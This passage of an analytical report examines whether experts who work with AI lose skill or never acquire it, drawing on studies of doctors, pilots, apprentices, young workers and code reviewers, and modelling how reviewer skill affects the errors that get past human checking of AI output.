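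Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, hiding a loss of skill caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the study, noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors without AI had found more large adenomas than those with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. That would be a serious problem, but it concerns how doctors work with AI, not what they can do without it. Cancers are also hard to overlook, so the two groups of patients may have differed more than the matching suggests.

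The evidence from colonoscopy is therefore mixed. During periods when doctors often have AI, they may do worse without it, but no study has shown that they permanently lose the ability to find growths.

### Ten minutes of help from a chatbot

Randomised experiments can establish cause more firmly, because chance decides who gets AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three such experiments. Participants worked through a series of problems, and half could consult OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had the answers ready. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem. Two experiments tested fraction arithmetic and the third tested reading comprehension, and each took about 15 minutes.

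| Final three problems, without AI | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could meet that cutoff by copying its answers, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping problems was small enough to be chance in the second experiment, but not in the other two.

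How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those who had AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the start, even though the groups did equally well on the first test.

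None of this shows that experts lose skills, since people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Part of the gap probably arose because the people without AI had just practised on a dozen similar problems, and that warm-up would make little difference to someone who has done the work for 20 years. The participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers and the researchers told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. A scientist assessing a weapon or a drug has much better reasons to keep going.

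The experiments are more informative about motivation, showing that a brief period of easy help can make people give up sooner when it ends. This fits what Budzyń and colleagues suspected about the Polish doctors. Persistence also matters when checking scientific work. Schwartz, the physicist who supervised Claude, needed hours to confirm that the central formula in its paper was wrong. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or grows with daily use.

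### What pilots forget

Airlines automated much of the work of flying decades ago, so there is a longer record of how automation affects skill for pilots than for doctors. Research on how pilots forget began even earlier, before modern cockpits. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient at flying by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking parts of the job, such as recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained, working out where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal.

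Modern airline pilots still fly, but computers do much of the flying for them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the same pattern appears in these pilots. The researchers put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. They first switched off the autopilot, which steers the aircraft, and then the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer.

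The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly survived, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off. During arrival, there was no significant difference between flying by hand and flying on autopilot. During approach, which the pilots flew only by hand, having the flight director on made no significant difference. They did worst when part of the automation was on. After breaking off a landing, a busy moment in any flight, they strayed from their assigned speed 12 times out of 32 when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle running, but only twice when they flew without either. Some pilots may have had more trouble working with the automation than without it.

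The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required them to think. In one test they had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground instead of the flight computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and switches to each new leg of the route automatically. Pilots missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. When they had flown arrivals by hand with the computer's route to follow, their average miss was under 1,000 feet. The researchers also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail to see whether the pilots would notice. Casner was most concerned about pilots' ability to mentally track where they were and where they should be going, which he described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

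In this study, hand skills may have lasted partly because the pilots still used them. Most of the pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none ever practised navigating by beacons alone. The researchers also had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. The 1971 experiment is better evidence that thinking skills fade faster than hand skills, because its pilots went without practice in both for the same four months.

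When asked at intervals what they were thinking about, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot, but only 7 percent when flying fully by hand. Casner and colleagues found a link between this mind-wandering and performance on the thinking tasks. They suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing, for instance by checking its calculations against their own rough estimates.

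This matters for critical science because checking an analysis is almost entirely thinking. A scientist who reviews an AI's simulation has to remember how such a calculation should proceed, keep track of what the AI has done and notice when a result looks odd. The pilots of 1971 lost similar abilities. The comparison is limited, though, because much of what pilots forget is procedure, such as the order of steps, which a scientist can usually look up. The studies do not show how quickly people lose the deeper judgment a physicist uses to recognize a suspicious term in an equation.

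### How fast skills fade, and whether they come back

No study supports a general rate of decay. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) puts the decline in pilots' thinking skills at 30 percent in four months and credits the figure to Casner and colleagues. But they tested pilots who were flying regularly and did not measure skill loss over four months. The four-month period comes from the 1971 experiment, in which people stopped practicing altogether. Skills may fade more slowly when people use AI for only part of their work or continue to check what it does.

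The best long-term example is a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Scientific American reported. Studies of the general public are harder to interpret. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites one in which people who relied heavily on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. It also cites an analysis of 57 studies in which older adults who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. In both cases causation could run the other way, since people with a poor sense of direction need more help navigating and people with failing memories may give up on new devices.

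Researchers know even less about recovery. Budzyń and colleagues stopped collecting data while the doctors were still using AI, Liu and colleagues gave their only test immediately after removing the AI, and Casner and colleagues studied each pilot for about five hours. The Norwegian trial came closest, but it could not measure recovery because it had not recorded a loss. To measure recovery, researchers would have to test the same experts without AI before they start using it, several times while they use it, and again after they stop. An institution that relies on AI would need such data to know whether its experts could take over again after a few days of practice or only after months of retraining.

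## Do beginners still become experts when AI does their work?

The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had learned to find growths long before they used AI. People who start their careers now may never gain that kind of experience if AI does the work that would have taught them, a problem called never-skilling. This could happen because employers hire fewer beginners, or because the beginners they do hire learn less.

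### The apprentice's bargain

In many professions, beginners do routine work in exchange for training. A junior lawyer reviews contracts for less than the work is worth to the firm, and learns from senior lawyers. Other ways of paying for training work badly. Few beginners can afford to buy years of a senior person's time, and lenders cannot repossess knowledge if a trainee fails to repay a loan. An employer that pays for the training itself may lose the trained employee to a rival. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains how routine work avoids these problems. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so it recovers its costs before the associate can leave.

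AI that reviews contracts for almost nothing would disrupt this arrangement. "The currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing," the economist Luis Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models when masters will still train apprentices in exchange for their work. In the model, the apprentice has no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so the master prolongs the training to get more work from the apprentice. AI raises the floor, which is how much an apprentice must know to be worth employing. It may also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. If the ceiling is more than about 2.72 times the floor, training is at least as profitable for the master as it was before AI. Below that ratio, the master has less knowledge to sell,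 training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeships.

The threshold is Euler's number, e, which a simplified calculation can explain. Suppose that a fully trained person produces X a year, that apprentices can leave at any time and live on whatever they can already produce, and that everyone discounts future income at a rate r. An apprentice with T years of unpaid training left will stay only if they currently produce no more than X·e^(−rT), because earning that amount from now on is worth as much as earning X starting in T years. The master therefore teaches just slowly enough to keep the apprentice from leaving. Valued at the start of the apprenticeship, the work the master collects is worth T·X·e^(−rT). A longer apprenticeship gives the master more years of free work, but the apprentice has to start at a lower level of skill. The master gains most when T = 1/r,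 which means the apprentice starts out producing X/e. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the apprenticeship lasts ten years.

At that length, the apprentice starts out producing X/e, about 37 percent of a trained person's output, X. AI that can do less than this on its own changes nothing, because the apprentice outperforms it from the first day. If AI can do more, the master has to teach the apprentice enough to beat it before getting any useful work in return. The master then has less knowledge left to trade for the apprentice's labour, and earns less unless AI also raises X.

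The threshold may matter less to a weapons laboratory or a drug regulator than to a law firm. These institutions pay their trainees a salary without billing anyone for their time, so they can keep training people at a loss if their budgets allow it. But a manager who needs junior staff mainly to run routine analyses will find it harder to justify hiring them once AI can do that work.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which learning can suffer even if every beginner still finds a job. In the model, people start as novices and later become experts. Each novice does routine work for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Since every expert needs several novices, only the better experts can afford to hire, and each passes their skill on to several people at once.

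Suppose there are 100 novices and each expert needs five for routine work, so the 20 best experts train them all. If AI takes over a fifth of that work, each expert needs only four. Then 25 experts can hire, and 20 novices learn from five experts who previously trained nobody. Output rises immediately, because the machines are more productive than novices and more experts are at work. But a fifth of the next generation has learned from weaker teachers and will pass on less. Ide finds that the resulting slowdown in growth can outweigh the initial gain. Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they cannot borrow against their future earnings, and wages cannot fall below zero.

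Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts enough supervision time that each can run more projects and train more people. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on whether new technology changes whom beginners learn from. The assumption that novices become exact copies of their mentors is too strong, but working near experienced people does seem to help. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a Fortune 500 company, where young engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced coworkers.

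In a field as small as nuclear weapons design, beginners whom the best experts no longer need could not join a slightly weaker team instead. Most would probably leave the field for other work.

### Entry-level hiring

US payroll data show that young people's employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly records of between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by how well language models could do their tasks and compared the top two fifths with the rest. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown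 as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to do tasks for them than to help with them. The apprenticeship models would predict this. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports that employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on written, standardised knowledge, while it rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. If that continues, employers will want more experienced workers but give fewer people the chance to gain experience.

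Critics dispute whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that they objected as soon as the first version of the study came out in August 2025. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, for example, which may have led firms to cut hiring more in some occupations than in others. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept growing since rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or account for remote work.

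Other findings weaken the case that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education that occupations require. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The researchers present their results as descriptive facts and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to study unemployment in the summer of 2026. They found that unemployment among recent graduates as a group had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job.

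These findings are consistent with the payroll data. Graduates who cannot get a job in an exposed occupation may take one elsewhere, which keeps unemployment down but still leaves the occupation with fewer beginners. Some young people may also never start looking. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes most of the fall in employment to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, and little of it to layoffs.

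The payroll results are least informative about universities, hospitals and regulators, the employers that matter most here. The results show a larger gap than national surveys do, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, the sectors these employers belong to. The government's hiring freeze is enough to explain why federal science agencies took on very few newcomers in 2025.

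### Learning with an assistant

Beginners who do get hired may learn less if AI does the hard parts for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Everyone could search the web and read the instructions, and half could also ask an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio and on reading and finding errors in code that used it.

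Participants who had used AI averaged about 50 percent on the 27-point quiz, and those who had not used it averaged about 65 percent. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the second figure as 67 percent in its summary, but the gap between the groups was 4.15 points, or about 15 percent of the quiz, which implies 65 percent. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions for the AI.

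The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learn to find errors by making mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them alone, while the typical AI user ran into one. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it separately.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on what participants asked the assistant to do. Twelve participants had it write or repair most of their code, or relied on it increasingly as they worked. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into three groups, which averaged 24 to 39 percent. Another twelve asked only about concepts, or had the assistant explain the code it wrote. Their groups averaged 65 to 86 percent, at least as high as the participants who had no AI. However, each group had between two and seven members, and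 participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were more curious or more able.

The experiment comes closer to testing never-skilling than most research on AI and skill, because the participants were learning something new. But more than half had been programming for at least seven years, and people with no experience might depend on AI more heavily. The study also lasted about an hour, whereas becoming an expert takes years. The researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. Someone who will need the library at work next week has more reason to learn it, though a junior employee with a deadline may feel the same pressure to hurry. Current AI agents can complete far longer programming tasks than the study's chat assistant could, with much less human involvement, so a beginner now has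 to make a deliberate effort to stay involved. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did.

The pilot studies hint that it may be hard to train people without AI because some will use it even when told not to. On Shen and Tamkin's first recruitment platform, 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After more explicit warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers had to change platforms and watch screen recordings to make sure that participants followed the rules.

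AI can also help people learn. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, it helped the less experienced doctors and did not leave them worse than before. The system pointed out what they might have missed, but they still handled the camera and examined the bowel themselves. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for students, citing research in which those with unrestricted access to a generative tool did better than their peers while using it and worse without it afterward. The paper argues that a tool need not have this effect if the student still has to attempt the problem, fail and revise. A tutor that gives hints and waits for an answer works this way, as does a supervisor who sends a student back to find the error in a calculation.

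### Doctoral students and junior scientists

Several groups of scientists have warned that AI will hinder the training of their successors. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that early-career professionals develop judgment by struggling with methods, data and cases, and that AI can cut that struggle short. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) fear a generation of scholars who can use the tools of science but cannot question them. They offer no data and say they exaggerated the risks on purpose.

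Researchers at two US national laboratories helped write *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes loss of skill, especially among junior researchers, as perhaps the most consequential of the risks to scientific institutions it discusses. But the evidence it cites on learning comes from Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers and a survey of AI users in general, neither of which followed doctoral students through their training.

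One case study by Emami and colleagues shows how AI can take a student's place. A specialist in complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, had never found time to write up a result. Google's Gemini 3 Pro planned and drafted the paper and filled in the proofs, while the specialist pointed out missing background and corrected a false assumption in one step. Emami and colleagues compare this to an expert working with a junior collaborator, and they think the process would probably have failed without the expert. A doctoral student would have been slower, but would have learned from the correction.

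An essay on a Boston University website describes how its author, who has a medical degree and a background in biostatistics, used AI during an internship at a pharmaceutical company to build software that finds published studies and extracts their statistics. The results looked good at first, but the author later found missing results and wrong statistics that the model's own quality control had not caught. The model had also invented a method where an established one existed. The author had no training as a software engineer and could not properly review the code. Neither could the computational biologists on the team, so they spot-checked the output and did not examine the code.

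The same person could therefore catch the AI's mistakes only in a field they had trained in. This is a single account from someone who had been lead statistician on more than 30 cardiology studies, so it does not describe a typical beginner. But many beginners could end up in the same position, because AI lets people produce work in fields they never learned. If their colleagues have not learned those fields either, nobody on the team can check the work.

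A better study would follow doctoral students who use AI to different degrees and test how well they can find, without AI, errors planted in analyses from their own field. It would take years, and by the end the students would be using different tools.

### How long a shortage takes to appear

An institution that trains too few people will not notice for a long time. Suppose it has 100 experts, 4 percent of whom leave each year, and training takes ten years. To stay at 100, it must take on four beginners a year. If it takes on only two, the number of experts does not change for ten years, because the people already in training keep finishing at the old rate. After that, two people finish training each year, while about four experts leave at first. The number of experts falls to 83 over the following decade and then gradually approaches 50, where only two would leave each year.

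| Years after the cut | Experts, if intake stays halved | Experts, if intake returns to four in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 83 | 83 |
| 30 | 72 | 72 |
| 40 | 65 | 81 |

If managers notice the shortage in year 20 and immediately return to the old intake, the shortage will still get worse for another ten years, because the new beginners have yet to finish their training. After that, the gap will take about 17 years to halve. The institution could speed this up by taking on more than four beginners a year, if it still has enough experts to teach them.

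The calculation leaves out several things that could improve the outcome. An institution might recruit experts from elsewhere, although few other employers train people to assess nuclear weapons. AI might shorten the training, in which case both the shortage and the recovery would come sooner. An institution might also need fewer experts if AI makes each of them more productive, so a fall to 72 would not necessarily be a failure. That depends largely on whether the remaining experts have enough time to check a growing volume of AI-assisted work.

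Headcounts could also hide the problem. Suppose the institution still takes on four beginners a year, but half of them rely on AI so heavily that they never learn to recognise its mistakes. It would still employ 100 people as experts, but the number who could catch an error would fall as in the table, to 83 after 20 years and 72 after 30. The institution would find this out only if it tested its staff without AI.

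## Does lost skill mean that more AI errors get through?

People who worry about deskilling and never-skilling assume that someone who cannot do a task cannot check it either. Researchers have rarely tested that assumption. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI gave doctors wrong advice.

### Checking work that you could not do

People often judge work they could not produce. An editor can tell that a chapter drags without being able to write a better one, and a hospital manager who has never performed surgery can see that one surgeon's patients recover more often than another's. These examples count against the sociologist Zhang's claim that verification requires the same expertise as production. Zhang calls the inability to check work that one took no part in producing a "verification gap".

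The critic and the manager can judge by results, because the critic tastes the food and the manager counts recoveries. If recovery took 20 years, the manager would have little evidence to judge by. The editor of a physics journal cannot wait for results either, and sends the paper to other physicists. Critical science is often in the same position, because someone has to judge the reasoning before any result can settle the matter. The counterexamples are therefore little reassurance for a weapons laboratory.

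Zhang narrows the claim when giving advice on teaching. The example is difference-in-differences, a method that estimates a policy's effect by comparing changes in places that adopted it with changes in places that did not. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. Zhang says that a student who understands this assumption well enough to test it can evaluate an AI's code, while a student who only knows which command to run cannot. The checker therefore needs to understand how the analysis can go wrong. Zhang's ideal student has also worked through a case by hand, and it is unclear whether people can gain that understanding without doing so.

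In medicine too, some checks are much easier than others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, hypothesizes that a doctor can easily check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, while checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. This fits earlier research, cited in the medical education paper *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which found that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to corroborate.

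*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) seems from its title to have measured this problem directly. It surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Each time, respondents worked on four mathematical problems, and those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The share of correct answers fell from 95 percent on the easiest problem to 48 percent on the hardest. On the hardest, the share who believed their answer was right was 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right, and 14 points higher than the share who said they could prove it.

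Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from finding solutions to verifying them. But they scored people's answers to the problems and asked how confident people were in their checking, without testing whether anyone could spot a wrong answer. They also asked the confidence questions only of people who had used ChatGPT, so the 35-point gap may partly reflect a difference in who responded. The study had no comparison group without AI, and its samples were tiny. The survey does suggest that some people knew they could not prove an answer they believed. As a better test, Hümmer and colleagues propose giving people deliberately wrong AI solutions and seeing whether they find the errors.

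### How much a reviewer adds

A reviewer can improve an AI's work by correcting its errors and can also spoil it by changing something that was right. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. After the review, the share of outputs that are wrong is

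final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the number of AI errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the number of errors the reviewer introduces. An example with illustrative values shows how the two interact.

| AI's error rate (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs wrongly changed (f) | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 2.4% |
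| 1% | 30% | 2% | 2.7% |

With the weaker AI, a reviewer whose catch rate falls from 60 to 30 percent lets through three more errors per hundred outputs, which is the harm people fear from deskilling. With the stronger AI, the same loss of skill lets through only 0.3 more errors per hundred, because there are so few to catch. But at either catch rate, a reviewer checking the stronger AI introduces more errors than they correct, so the final error rate is higher than the AI's own 1 percent.

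A reviewer helps only if e × d, the share of answers where they catch an error, is greater than (1 − e) × f, the share where they wrongly change a correct answer. If f is 2 percent, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors improves on any AI that is wrong more than about 3.2 percent of the time. For a reviewer who catches 30 percent, the threshold is about 6.3 percent. Lost skill therefore lets more errors through and means that, as AI improves, human review stops being useful sooner. It could also raise f, if people who understand less make more bad corrections.

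### Doctors who follow wrong advice

The best-known experiment on how experience affects the catch rate is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The first two columns below show the results as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the last column combines them using the 12-in-40 error rate.

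| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

When a suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists reached the right answer more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still erred more than half the time. A radiologist who copied every suggestion, right or wrong, would have erred 30 percent of the time, and only the very experienced group did slightly better than that.

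These figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic. An AI that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases is far worse than the ones hospitals use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, so they might have misread some of the 12 even without one. The inexperienced radiologists had not yet acquired the skill, so the experiment is better evidence about never-skilling than about experts who are out of practice.

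Later experiments have used real AI systems. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without. The tool marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. It raised a false alarm on half of the scans. The three inexperienced radiologists were certain that the marked spot was healthy in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRI scans when they used the tool. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

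Experience seems to have protected the experts from false alarms, although each group had only three people. The tool also helped the beginners find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69 percent without it, while the experts found almost all of them either way. A hospital that took the tool away from its beginners to avoid the false alarms would miss more aneurysms.

An AI's errors are harder to catch when it fails to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they worked with the AI. The sample was small and contained unusually many AI errors. But the readers were working professionals who could find most of those cancers on their own,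 so the extra misses came from having the AI rather than from a loss of skill.

Trainee radiologists showed a similar pattern when they moved from reading an image to deciding what to do for the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents saw breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4 percent of the cases where residents had classified the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they changed their plan for the patient to follow it. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right plan, happened in only 4.3 percent of evaluations. A test of the residents' image reading alone would have missed the problem.

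Teaching people about AI does not reliably stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other half, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the planted errors. The trial did not include untrained doctors, so it could not measure how much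 the course helped.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which doctors received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. Much of what looks like misplaced trust in AI may be the ordinary habit of taking advice when unsure.

Studies in medicine do not consistently show a benefit from expertise. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that expertise has mixed effects on how clinicians act on AI advice. In what appears to be an earlier version of the review, four studies found that experts followed the AI less often than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship. Even the experts who followed the AI less often may not have been better at catching its mistakes, because they may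 also have rejected more of its correct advice.

The experiments support part of the usual argument, since people with less skill generally catch fewer AI errors, at least when reading images. But skilled people also miss many errors, for reasons unrelated to losing skill. An institution that kept its experts fully in practice would still have to get them to use their own judgment after an AI has given its answer.

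### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewers

The third row of the formula's table, in which a competent reviewer makes a good AI worse, has a rough parallel in real trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The typical score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors failed to benefit from its better answers because some wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

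*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a broader result from a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. People and AI together did better than people alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments used systems much simpler than today's, and the results varied widely. But AI has improved a great deal since then, so reviewers are now more likely to be working with an AI that is better at the task than they are.

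Checking an accurate AI can still be worthwhile, because the formula treats all errors as equally bad, and in critical science they are not. Suppose a missed AI error does k times as much harm as a wrong change to a correct output. Review then reduces the total harm if k × e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. If the AI errs 1 percent of the time, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of correct outputs, k has to exceed 3.3. For a drug regulator, k might easily be that high if the missed error would put a dangerous drug on the market and the wrong change would delay a safe one by a month. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 30 percent, k has to exceed 6.6.

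The formula also assumes that the reviewer makes the final decision. If a reviewer who disagrees with the AI has to ask for a new calculation or a second opinion, most mistaken objections will delay the work without introducing an error. That lowers f, so human review can remain worthwhile with a much better AI. This safeguard works only if the second check is reasonably independent of the first.

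As AI improves, then, the case for human review rests on rare errors that would do great harm. Reviewers also get the least practice at catching these errors. Someone who checks 200 analyses a year will come across about 20 wrong ones if the AI errs 10 percent of the time, and two if it errs 1 percent of the time. If it errs 0.1 percent of the time, they will come across about one every five years, and may not recognise it. With so little feedback, reviewers can hardly know whether they are still good at the job.

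Reviewers may also be less careful when the AI is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters evaluated job applications with help from AI. Those with a higher-quality AI read the applications less carefully, and performed worse, than those with a deliberately imperfect one. If scientists behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of the AI's errors as its error rate falls, and an institution that upgrades its AI will gain less than it expects.

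Even the most skilled and attentive reviewer cannot see some failures, because they show up only across many cases. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers discovered the problem by comparing its warnings with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays. The program had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Doctors had been seeing the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out the overall error rate.

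### When there is too much to review

A skilled, attentive reviewer can still run out of time. The most detailed evidence comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed per month. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

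The company's total output tripled, because it also had more active developers, but the number of people reviewing code grew by only half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
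| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The effect on errors could be large even if nobody's skill changed. If human reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in the work they review, they catch 53 percent of all errors when they review 89 percent of the work, and 41 percent when they review 68 percent. Reviewers may also check work less carefully when they approve it without comment, which would make the real fall greater. This calculation doesn't cover whether AI reviewers can catch the errors that human reviewers no longer catch.

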